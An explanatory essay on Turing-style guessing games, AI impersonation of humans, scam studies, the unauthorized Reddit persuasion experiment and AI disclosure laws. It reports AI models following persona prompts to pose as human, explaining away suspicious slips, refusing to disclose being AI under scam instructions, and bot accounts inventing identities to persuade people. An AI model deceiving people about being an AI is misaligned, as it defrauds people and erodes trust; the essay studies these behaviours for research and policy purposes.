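Better questions would not answer the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 objection that a machine could reply sensibly to anything without being intelligent. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* imagines a machine built for conversations of up to an hour. The number of things people can type in an hour is enormous but finite, so programmers list every possible conversation in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a message, the machine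 finds the stored conversations that start with it, picks one at random and sends the next line. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that start with all three messages, and so on. Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Nobody could build this machine. Even if a judge had only 1,000 possible messages to choose from at each turn, a four-turn chat could go 10¹² ways and an 11-turn chat 10³³ ways. But Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle. If something so simple could pass, then intelligence can't just be the ability to pass. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows this. Even if the reply is right, four short answers are unlikely to give judges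 enough language to tell.

Block's argument doesn't show that language models are unintelligent, because they don't look up whole conversations, and Block allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. In another of his examples, which is closer to the guessing games, a man plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He seems brilliant until we learn how he does it. Block concludes that a performance is misleading to the extent that it echoes somebody else's intelligence. A model with a persona prompt writes its own sentences, but the researchers worked out what sort of character judges would believe, so its score partly reflects their work.

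### Being like a human and being able

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agrees with Turing that anything that passed the test would be intelligent, but considers the test far too narrow. He describes an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. The island's philosophers decide that a machine certainly flies if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats would all fail this test, although they can fly. French argues that the Turing test likewise detects only the intelligence of a human from a particular culture.

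French thought a good judge could always expose a machine that hadn't lived a human life. Before the game, the judge would ask a group of people to rate, for example, "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear or a glamorous film star, or dry leaves as a hiding place. The judge would then ask both witnesses the same questions and pick as the human the one whose ratings were closer to the group's average. French believed that such ratings depend on countless associations that people acquire through experience and that nobody could program into a computer.

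French's prediction now looks too strong. Statistics from a large collection of web pages can produce sensible answers to some of these questions, and language models learn from far more text. But the judges in the guessing games had no survey results to compare the answers with, so passing was much easier than it would have been in French's version.

The results support French's main point that resembling a human is different from being capable. GPT-4o without a persona won 21% of its side-by-side games, while ELIZA won 23%. A score that measured general capability would put them far apart, because GPT-4o can write working programs and discuss almost any subject, whereas ELIZA rearranges the user's sentences. When GPT-4o was given a persona in the one-partner experiment, judges called it human about as often as they called people human, although the instructions gave it no new abilities.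 The persona prompts even helped by making models show less of what they knew. Turing expected something similar when he wrote that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately get sums wrong.

Block distinguishes what a system has the capacity to do from what it is disposed to do. A being with the capacity to act intelligently might act stupidly because it believes that acting intelligently isn't in its interest. So a low score in a guessing game doesn't show that a model can't pass, because it might pass with different instructions. A high score shows that the model can keep up at least that kind of conversation. Capability does matter when the instructions are the same, since GPT-4.5 did better than Llama with the same persona.

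Jones and Bergen treat the game as a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. In 1950, the most obvious difference between a machine and a person was the machine's lack of intelligence, but a modern model may stand out because it is too helpful or too well informed. They also describe the game as measuring substitutability, which is whether a machine can take a person's place without the other party noticing. This depends on who is being replaced, since a machine that can stand in for a stranger in a five-minute chat may be unable to stand in for a colleague or an old friend.

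Ideas about which abilities require intelligence have also changed. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford recalled that Pascal's calculating machine had astonished European scholars three centuries earlier, because arithmetic was a rare skill that seemed to require intellect. People tend to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it easily. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote about the test and shifting conceptions of intelligence in *Science* in 2024, told *Communications of the ACM* that the idea of the Turing test "has been taken too literally". Jones said in the same *Communications* article that we have a poor understanding of what intelligence is, even in humans. He thought the game might be more useful for checking whether people are comfortable talking to a customer service chatbot.

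Researchers seem to have reached a similar view in practice. *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) notes that nearly every AI textbook presents the test as important, yet reports of programs passing it have had relatively little effect. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* which argues that the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. According to the article, the test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences how people talk about artificial general intelligence.

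### Able to deceive, or inclined to?

In Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". A machine that passes has led somebody to believe something false. Its ability to deceive is how often it can do this when it tries, which is different from its inclination to deceive, or how often it would try without being told to.

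A win rate doesn't measure a model's inclination to deceive, because the researchers told the language models to convince the judge that they were human. GPT-4.5 received this instruction both with and without a persona, but its win rates were 73% and 36% respectively. If the score measured willingness to deceive, a character sketch and some advice on style shouldn't have doubled it. ELIZA has no aims, and judges still took it for the human in nearly a quarter of games.

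The score is better evidence of ability, but even there it can mix two things. Suppose a model keeps up the pretence in a share t of its games and gives up in the rest, perhaps by admitting that it is an AI. Its overall win rate is then

win rate = t × w₁ + (1 − t) × w₀

where w₁ is its win rate when it keeps up the pretence and w₀ its win rate when it doesn't. A model that keeps it up in 80% of games, wins 70% of those and loses all the others has a win rate of 56%. So does a less convincing model that never gives up and wins 56% of all its games. Researchers can tell these apart by searching the transcripts for admissions. But in a game where the model has orders to pretend, t measures obedience, which isn't the same as an inclination to deceive.

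In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen asked ChatGPT for a prompt and explained that it was for a Turing test. ChatGPT wrote most of the prompt, including an instruction to answer "naturally" that it is human if anybody asks. The players knew that one of their two partners was a machine. Helping with a game that everyone has agreed to play is weak evidence about what a model would do to people outside such a game.

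Hayes and Ford expected that a winning machine would have to be "an artificial con artist" that constantly thought about the impression it was making, hid its inhuman talents and was ready to defend itself if the judge became suspicious. The side-by-side games suggest that the machine need not do all of this work itself. GPT-4.5 performed convincingly, but researchers supplied much of the strategy.

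A test of a model's inclination to deceive would need a person who sincerely wants to know whether they're talking to a human and hasn't agreed to a game. The model shouldn't have been told to pose as a person, and lying should help it with its task in some conversations but not in others. For example, a model booking appointments might deal with one receptionist who refuses to talk to machines and another who doesn't mind. If the model claimed to be human much more often to the first receptionist, that would be evidence that it's inclined to deceive when doing so is useful. Researchers would also have to check that the model correctly says what it is in a neutral conversation, because a false answer could be due to confusion. Whether the receptionist believes the claim is a separate question about the model's ability to deceive.

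*RealityTest*, the study of whether models admit to being AI, comes closest to measuring deceptiveness. Without a role to play, Claude Opus 4.6 usually identified itself as an AI, and when it didn't, it wasn't necessarily lying, since a model can also avoid the question. It hardly ever identified itself as an AI when ordered not to, but that mostly shows how closely it follows instructions. A model could therefore be very good at passing as human in a game and still answer honestly when nobody has told it to pretend.

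### What the judge contributes

Hayes and Ford also object that the game breaks a basic rule of experimental psychology, which is never to design an experiment to detect nothing. A machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference, so a pass could mean that the machine's intelligence is genuine or that the judge didn't know what to ask.

Statistics can solve part of this problem. Researchers can decide in advance which win rates they will treat as close enough to 50%, such as 45% to 55%, and then test whether the machine's true rate falls inside that range. If the true rate were exactly 50%, they would need about 860 games to have an 80% chance of showing this. Such a result couldn't be blamed on too small a study, but other judges or better questions might still reveal a difference. A result like GPT-4.5's 73% avoids the objection, since the judges did find a difference and drew the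 wrong conclusion from it.

Hayes and Ford add that the game can detect only complete success. This is true of a pass or fail verdict in a single game, but win rates over many games show degrees of humanlikeness. People vary in humanlikeness too, and Hayes and Ford point out that in a contest where one player must always be judged a machine, half of the human population would fail.

A score could also change because the judges do, without any change in the machine. Hayes and Ford report that in the early years of the Loebner Prize, judges instantly recognised some programs because they resembled ELIZA, which had seemed quite human when it was new. Some judges also rated a woman as a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs. Jones similarly told Communications of the ACM that players of his own game who expected models to do well were more likely to mistake a person for a human-sounding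 model.

Sociologists have used the same kind of game to study people, and treat the judge as part of what they are measuring. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, studied people who can talk like members of a specialist group without having done what its members do, such as a science journalist who has spent years talking to physicists. Judges found it hard to tell a pretender who knew the group's language well from a real member, and easier to identify one who didn't. Collins and Evans (2014), in *Quantifying the Tacit*, report trials involving blind people, colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. A colour-blind person has heard other people talk about colour all their life, but most people have heard very little about what it is like to have perfect pitch.

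This offers another answer to French. A language model has never hidden in a pile of leaves, but it has learned from a great deal of writing by people who have. Like the journalist, it may be able to talk convincingly about things it has never done. Segersven and Henttonen think critics who dismiss this as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence a fluent conversation requires.

They also argue that Turing test results "are not properties of models alone". In their account, judges identify an imitator when the judges' ability to apply the right criteria exceeds the imitator's fluency. They name four factors in the result, of which only the first is clearly a property of the model: how competent the model is in the particular social world, the prompt, how many signs of membership the human participants share, and how well those participants understand AI.

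### Separating the judge from the witness

A simple formula can express the idea that the result depends on the judge and the machine together:

log(p / (1 − p)) = s − h

Here p is the probability of a correct verdict, s is the judge's skill and h is the machine's humanlikeness. The left side is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a judge who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4. On the log-odds scale, 50% is 0, 73% is about 1 and 27% is about −1. The formula is easiest to apply to side-by-side games, where a judge's bias towards answering "human" can't affect the score.

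The score depends only on the difference between the judges' skill, s, and the machine's humanlikeness, h. A skill of 0 against a humanlikeness of 0 gives 50%, and so does a skill of 3 against a humanlikeness of 3. An average score therefore can't show whether poor judges met a clumsy machine or excellent judges met a very convincing one. In this invented example, two groups of judges each meet two machines.

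| Judges | Older machine (h = −0.4) | Newer machine (h = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners (s = 0) | 60% right | 35% right |
| Practised judges (s = 1) | 80% right | 60% right |

Suppose that one study tests beginners with the older machine and another, three years later, tests practised judges with the newer one. The machine and the judges have both improved, but both studies report 60%. A similar effect may partly explain why bots on the two *Human or Not* sites fooled players in about 40% of games both in 2023 and later.

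All four results together remove the ambiguity. Comparing the rows shows that practice raises the log-odds by 1 against either machine, and comparing the columns shows that the newer machine lowers them by 1 for either group. More generally, researchers can have many judges each meet several of the same machines, then compare each judge's results across machines to see how the machines differ, and compare judges who met the same machine to see how their skill differs. The zero point is still arbitrary, so researchers usually set the judges' average skill to 0. On that scale, GPT-4.5 with its persona has a humanlikeness of about 1, and ELIZA has about −1.2.

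Jones and Bergen's undergraduates and online participants faced the same six machines, so their results allow a rough check of the formula. If the undergraduates were simply more skilled, their advantage in log-odds should be the same against every machine. Calculated from the published win rates, it ranges from about 0.35 to 0.93. Sampling error could easily explain that much variation, so the formula fits these results well. The average advantage is about 0.6, which means the undergraduates' odds of being right were nearly twice those of the online participants.

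It may be wrong to call this advantage skill, however. In a side-by-side game the human rival matters too, so the formula needs another term:

log(p / (1 − p)) = s + r − h

where r is the humanlikeness of the human witness. Undergraduates judged other undergraduates and online participants judged other online participants, so s and r changed together. The students may have been better judges or more convincing witnesses. Or, as Jones and Bergen suggest, sharing a campus may have helped.

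Researchers could find out by having each group judge games with witnesses from the other group. If students are better judges, they should do better with both kinds of witness. If students are more convincing witnesses, both groups of judges should do better when the human is a student. If the advantage comes from sharing a campus, only students who judge students should have it. A study would need about 260 games for each group of judges it compares to reliably detect an advantage of 0.5, which would raise accuracy from 50% to 62%.

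Judges from different studies can be compared if they all meet the same machine. ELIZA is suitable because its rules don't change. In Jones and Bergen's one-partner studies of 2023 and 2024, judges separated ELIZA from people about equally well, with a d' of about 1.2 both times. So there is no sign that the judges in the second study were more skilled, which could have hidden an improvement in the machines. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the clues that expose ELIZA are different from those that would expose a slangy language model.

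The formula also assumes that a more skilled judge does better against every machine. Someone who always relies on length will easily identify a wordy machine but rarely a terse one, and someone who guesses by tossing a coin will be right half the time against any machine. No single value of s can describe either judge. Researchers can add a second number for how strongly a judge's verdicts depend on the machine, which would be 0 for the coin-tosser. Even two numbers can't describe GPT-4 as a judge in the study by Zhao and colleagues, because its skill depended on whether it was looking for the AI or the human.

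Fixed texts are still the cleanest way to compare judges, because the witness can't change from one judge to the next. When Zhao and colleagues asked judges to find GPT-5's answers, GPT-5 as a judge scored a d' of 2.09 and people scored 0.77. The texts were the same, so the difference must come from the judges. Live games also test how well judges ask questions, which fixed texts can't measure.

### Which experiment measures what

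Researchers can measure a model's ability at a task or its inclination to deceive without a guessing game, because neither measurement requires anyone to decide whether the witness is human. They can measure the other quantities in the table by changing one part of the side-by-side game at a time.

| To measure | Keep the same | Vary | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability at a task | Questions and marking | The model | Correct answers |
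| What the model adds to a win rate | Persona prompt, judges and human witnesses | The model | Wrong verdicts |
| What the prompt adds to a win rate | Model, judges and human witnesses | The persona prompt | Wrong verdicts, with new judges for the best prompt |
| Ability to deceive | Model, judges and human witnesses | Whether the model has orders to pose as human | Increase in wrong verdicts |
| Inclination to deceive | Model, sincere questions and no orders to pose as human | Whether a lie would help with the model's task | False claims to be human |
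| Judges' skill | Machines, prompts and human witnesses, or finished transcripts | The judges | Correct verdicts |
| Effect of a shared background | Machine and prompt | Which group the judge and the human witness come from | Correct verdicts for each pairing |

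## What do the games say about impersonation outside them?

Every judge in a guessing game knows that some of the partners are machines, but someone who gets a friendly message from a stranger usually has no such warning. A win rate therefore doesn't measure the share of people a machine would fool in ordinary life, where some conditions make impersonation easier and others make it harder.

### What changes outside a game

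Outside the games, people get no warning that they may be talking to a machine, and that probably helps the impersonator most. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a theory that people believe by default that others are who they claim to be, and expect a machine that fools a suspicious judge to pass as human more easily in everyday life.

Attackers can also choose their victims. A win rate is an average over whoever signed up to judge, but a scammer needs only the people who respond. A machine that fools one person in a hundred will fool 1,000 out of 100,000. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims. Operators there look for targets who are lonely, responsive and not very sceptical. They drop people who keep expressing doubts, so they would soon drop anyone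 who behaved like a good judge.

An impersonator has many more chances to slip up over several weeks, but the target may also grow fond of it and start to excuse its mistakes.

Unlike a player, the target of an impersonation can check a claimed identity by ringing their bank, asking a mutual friend or insisting on meeting. The attacker also has to get the target to do something, such as send money, rather than just guess wrong, and people may take more care with their savings than with a game.

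### Most accusations would be wrong

Outside a game, nobody tells you what share of your contacts are machines, and that share determines how far you can trust your guesses. AI21's players correctly identified 60% of machines but mistook 27% of people for machines. If someone equally skilled had 1,000 contacts and 5% were machines, they would flag 30 of the 50 machines and about 257 of the 950 people. Only about 10% of those flags would be right.

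In general, if b is the share of machines, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of accusations that are right = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

| Machines among contacts | Accusations that are right | Machines among those called human |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 36% | 12% |
| 50% | 69% | 35% |

With these two rates, accusations are right more often than wrong only if machines make up more than 31% of contacts. The judge's skill is still useful below that level. If only 5% of contacts are machines, an accusation raises the probability that the contact is a machine from 5% to 10%.

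Making fewer accusations doesn't help much. With the same sensitivity (a d' of 0.87), a judge who accused only 5% of people would catch about 22% of machines, and 19% of the accusations would be right. A judge with a d' of 2 could catch 60% of machines while accusing 4% of people, but more than half of the accusations would still be wrong.

Whether a suspicion is worth acting on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At a base rate of 5%, the judge makes about 8.5 wrong accusations for every right one, so acting on them is worthwhile only if letting a machine through does at least 8.5 times as much harm as treating a person as a machine. Hanging up and calling the bank back is easily worthwhile, because a genuine bank employee loses only a few minutes. Banning someone from a forum or ignoring a plea for help may not be worthwhile.

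False accusations probably harm some people more than others. In some games, players mistook people for machines because of their correct spelling or long, informative paragraphs. Anyone who learned a language from textbooks might be misjudged for the same reasons. People accused of being machines would find it hard to prove otherwise in text, because a machine could write the same thing.

### Passing as someone in particular

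Most guessing games test whether a machine can pass as a human. A fraudster who writes to you as your brother has to pass as a particular person you know. The Personal Imitation Game, by Wellyanto and colleagues, tests this harder kind of impersonation.

The judge chatted in a shared room with two players labelled X and Y. One was the target, whom the judge knew, and the other was an impersonator. They had up to ten minutes to discuss a set problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper or defusing a bomb in a museum, before the judge said which player was the target. The set topics were meant to prevent questions that would make the game too easy, such as what the judge gave the target for a birthday. Players who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic risked losing the round's prize.

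Ten groups of three friends first played without any machine, taking turns in each role. A correct verdict earned the judge and the target $5 each, and a wrong one earned the impersonator $10. Judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%, so they may have done no better than chance. In interviews, players said they had relied on writing style, personality and biographical facts.

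The system that imitated the paper's lead author ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its instructions included a description of his writing style, his scores on a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system also retrieved 50 passages from an archive of 434,085 messages that he and his contacts had exchanged over about a decade. Its replies took around 25 seconds, close to the human median of 26.

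Twenty of the author's friends, all men who had known him for two to 13 years, played in pairs. Nobody told them a machine was involved.

| Round | Target | Impersonator | Judge picked the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine in the author's place | A friend | 7 of 10 |
| 2 | A friend | Another friend | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | The author | Machine | 13 of 20 |

In round 1, judges usually took the machine for the author when the alternative was a friend imitating him. In round 3, they usually chose the author over the machine. It is plausible that the machine is more convincing than a friend but less convincing than the author himself, though guessing could explain either result. Round 3 was also flawed. The author may have seemed less like himself because he was answering two chats at once, while a separate copy of the machine handled each game. But all the judges had already read the machine's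 messages in round 1, and half of them had spent that round imitating the author, which may have helped them tell the two apart.

When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only six of the 20 participants said they had suspected it. This setup is closer to everyday life than a standard guessing game, because the judges were looking for a friend, not a machine. There is no comparable figure for a session with only human players, so the question itself may have made some of the six suspicious.

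The machine often exaggerated its imitation. It used too many emojis, and one player noticed "Yo bruh" three times in messages that all had the same format. It let an insult pass when the real author would have retaliated. One judge recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The machine was given the same exchange but missed the reference.

Wellyanto and colleagues describe another test, based on one person's private messages, in which current methods failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers. An imitation of a particular person may therefore be most dangerous for people who know the victim only slightly, such as colleagues in another office.

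A criminal wouldn't normally have the target's autobiography or personality scores, but could get years of messages from a hacked account. The system needed no special hardware or extra model training, and each call to the model cost about four cents. Outside the game, though, a suspicious friend can ask the birthday question, which is a good defence unless the stolen messages contain the answer.

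A person's voice may be easier to copy convincingly than their writing style. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners judged a cloned voice and a real recording of the speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The listeners heard recordings, so the results don't show how convincing a clone would be to a relative who asked it questions.

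### A week of messages

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a machine could gain people's trust over a longer period. They told participants they would exchange WhatsApp messages with two people for a week, in a study of how relationships form online. One partner was really a machine running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a person from the lead author's university with six hours of training. Both followed a seven-day plan based on romance scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic.

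The machine had a persona and a detailed life story. Its software split long replies into short messages, added typos and delays, kept daily summaries and sometimes restarted the conversation after a silence. Participants were asked to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, and 22 of the 32 who enrolled finished.

Participants reported more trust in the machine than in the human partner, especially emotional trust, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The machine succeeded with 46% of participants and the person with 18%.

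The gap in compliance is less reliable than it looks. With 22 participants, the percentages mean that about ten people installed the machine's app and four installed the person's. Because everyone met both partners, a gap of six would be statistically significant on a standard test only if nobody had installed the person's app alone. The partners also recommended different kinds of app, and some participants may simply have found the machine's productivity app more useful than the person's puzzle app.

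The human partners chatted as part of their regular jobs and may not have tried very hard. Gressel and colleagues argue that real scammers, who have months of practice and work under threat, would probably do better. Still, the machine's advantage in attentiveness could carry over to a real scam, since software doesn't get tired.

Some participants had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. The machine mostly managed to explain away suspicious behavior. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, it could recover by claiming to be forgetful.

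After the week, the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, and 20 of the 22 participants (91%) correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that something had been obvious. That can explain why participants felt they should have known, but not how they picked the right partner. The announcement had in effect turned the week into a side-by-side game. The messages evidently contained usable signs that most participants had missed or explained away until then, so in this study at least, the lack of a warning mattered more than any lack of skill.

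Real scams also differ from the games because they mix human and machine writing. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate messages, polish drafts and suggest replies. Workers pasted the results into chats, and senior staff took over to extract money. The researchers found no scam that was automated from start to finish, partly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. If a target asks "Are you a bot?", a criminal who is pasting in a chatbot's sentences can truthfully answer "no".

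### The experiment on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich went further and used people who hadn't volunteered for a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-generated comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* says that people reviewed the comments before they were posted. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posted more than a thousand comments and posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

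Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. By this measure, AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones in a draft of the study, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*. The researchers later decided not to publish, so the figure never went through the checks that come with publication.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how often people judged the comments to be human. Nobody asked the users whether a person had written the comments, and a good argument can change someone's mind whoever wrote it. The invented identities matter because some comments claimed experiences that no machine has had, which could make an argument more persuasive.

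The forum's moderators and Reddit objected that users had never consented. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions weren't legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

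Researchers have a scientific reason not to disclose that a machine is present, since people who know behave differently. Gressel and colleagues deceived their participants for this reason, but those participants had agreed to be in a study, the researchers had screened them for distress, and they could have their data deleted afterwards. The Reddit users had agreed to none of this, and the need for secrecy doesn't explain why the experiment had to be done on them.

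### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

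The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the rule. The use of AI counts as obvious only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt about it. Disclosing it in the terms and conditions isn't enough. The system must also say that it is an AI when someone asks or seems likely to be confused. An AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates must say on whose behalf it is acting.

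The rule exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and the European Commission (2026) gives the example of a study of whether people can tell AI from humans in conversation. Academic guessing games can therefore continue. An experiment like the one on Reddit might also be exempt, although research ethics would still apply. It is less clear how the rule applies to a commercial guessing site, whose bots have to deny being bots.

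The duty also covers only direct interaction. If a person reviews a chatbot's draft and sends it as their own message, the recipient isn't dealing directly with an AI. The scam workers who paste replies from ChatGPT seem to fall outside Article 50, though fraud laws apply to them.

The United States has no single equivalent. Federal law against deceptive business practices can require a company to disclose a chatbot, but only where customers wouldn't expect one and its presence is likely to affect what they do. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) and Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describe laws that vary by state.

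| State | What the law covers | When the bot's user must disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Trade with consumers who might take the bot for a person | No set moment |
| New Jersey | Selling or advertising merchandise or real estate | At the start |
| California | Bots meant to mislead people in order to win a sale or a vote | No set moment |
| Utah | Consumer transactions | When the consumer clearly asks |
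| Utah | High-risk services from regulated professionals | At the start |
| New York | Companion chatbots | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours |

California's rule is narrow because it requires an intent to mislead for a particular purpose, and that intent can be hard to prove. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the rule but stalled in committee. The rules in the table may not cover a bot that invents a life story to win an argument about immigration, unless it is used to sell something or sway a vote.

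States have moved faster on companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a relationship with the user. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted 12 states with such laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September, and they expected the other nine to take effect in 2027, though Wiley Connect gives 1 October 2026 for Connecticut. New York has also passed a law barring developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with children. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

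Disclosure rules should work reasonably well on businesses that have a reputation and money to lose, but they do little about criminals, who can tell a model to deny being an AI. Gressel and colleagues gave their persona instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then asked each model in five different ways whether it was an AI, putting each question 20 times. None of the three ever disclosed that it was. Labels could even help swindlers a little, because if every honest company labels its bots, people may start to assume that an unlabelled partner must be human.

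### Should counterfeit people be illegal?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted much stricter rules. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, he compared machines that pass as humans to forged banknotes. A forged note harms others besides the person who accepts it, because money is useful only while people trust it. Societies therefore punish both making forgeries and knowingly passing them on. Dennett argued that fake people similarly damage the trust that agreements and democratic debate depend on. People find it almost impossible not to treat a fluent speaker as a person, so he didn't expect them to protect themselves by being careful. He wanted severe penalties for making counterfeit people or passing them along. He also wanted to require technical marks that would reveal them.

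A ban on making counterfeit people would have to define what counts as making one, which is difficult. In the side-by-side games, GPT-4.5 imitated a person poorly until researchers added a persona prompt, so the ban would have to cover either every capable language model or a page of instructions that anyone can write. It would also cover games whose players have agreed to be fooled. A banknote printed for a film becomes a problem only when somebody tries to spend it, and a machine with a persona likewise seems to become a problem only when somebody uses it to deceive people who haven't agreed to be fooled.

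Humans also use false personas. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues about posing as a successful woman in the beauty industry who longed for love. A victim of that persona loses just as much money and trust in strangers as a victim of a chatbot. Dennett could answer that machines can impersonate people on a far larger scale than one person can, much as a printing press lets a forger threaten a whole currency. That is a fair reason to treat machines more strictly than individual liars, but it supports a ban on undisclosed use at least as well as a ban on making the machines. Article 50 already comes close to a ban on undisclosed use, though with much lighter penalties than Dennett had in mind.

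### Checking identity instead of style

The law may not be able to keep undisclosed machines away, and there is only weak evidence so far that people can learn to recognise them. Feedback and practice have produced small or uncertain gains in the guessing games, and attackers can change their prompts faster than anyone can retrain the public. Gressel and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious partner to do counting or spatial tasks that people do better than language models, but these tasks won't expose a human scammer who uses a chatbot only for the wording.

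Gressel and colleagues tested three automatic filters on 250 synthetic romance-scam conversations, and none correctly detected any of them. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter, flagged 98% of conversations about fake tax demands, but a romance scam consists mostly of kind messages until someone mentions money. OpenAI's filter flagged some of the romance conversations for the wrong reasons. For example, it classified a remark about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

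People who check a sender's identity don't have to judge whether the message sounds human. Someone who gets an urgent request that appears to come from a relative can call back on a number they already had, or ask a question whose answer was never written down. A video call is a weaker check, because scam operations now routinely use face-swapping software for short "verification" calls.

Digital credentials could make such checks routine. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold proof of what an AI agent is and whom it represents. Others have proposed credentials that prove an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. Either would help honest users prove who they are and spare some people false accusations. But a credential only shows who holds an account, and someone else may have written the message. Scam operations already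 buy identities for $70 to $100 each to set up dating and social media profiles.

Training may work better if it teaches people when to check rather than how to spot a machine. A rule such as "never invest through a platform that an online friend recommends" doesn't depend on how many of a person's contacts are machines, and it protects equally against a chatbot, a trafficked worker or a mix of the two.
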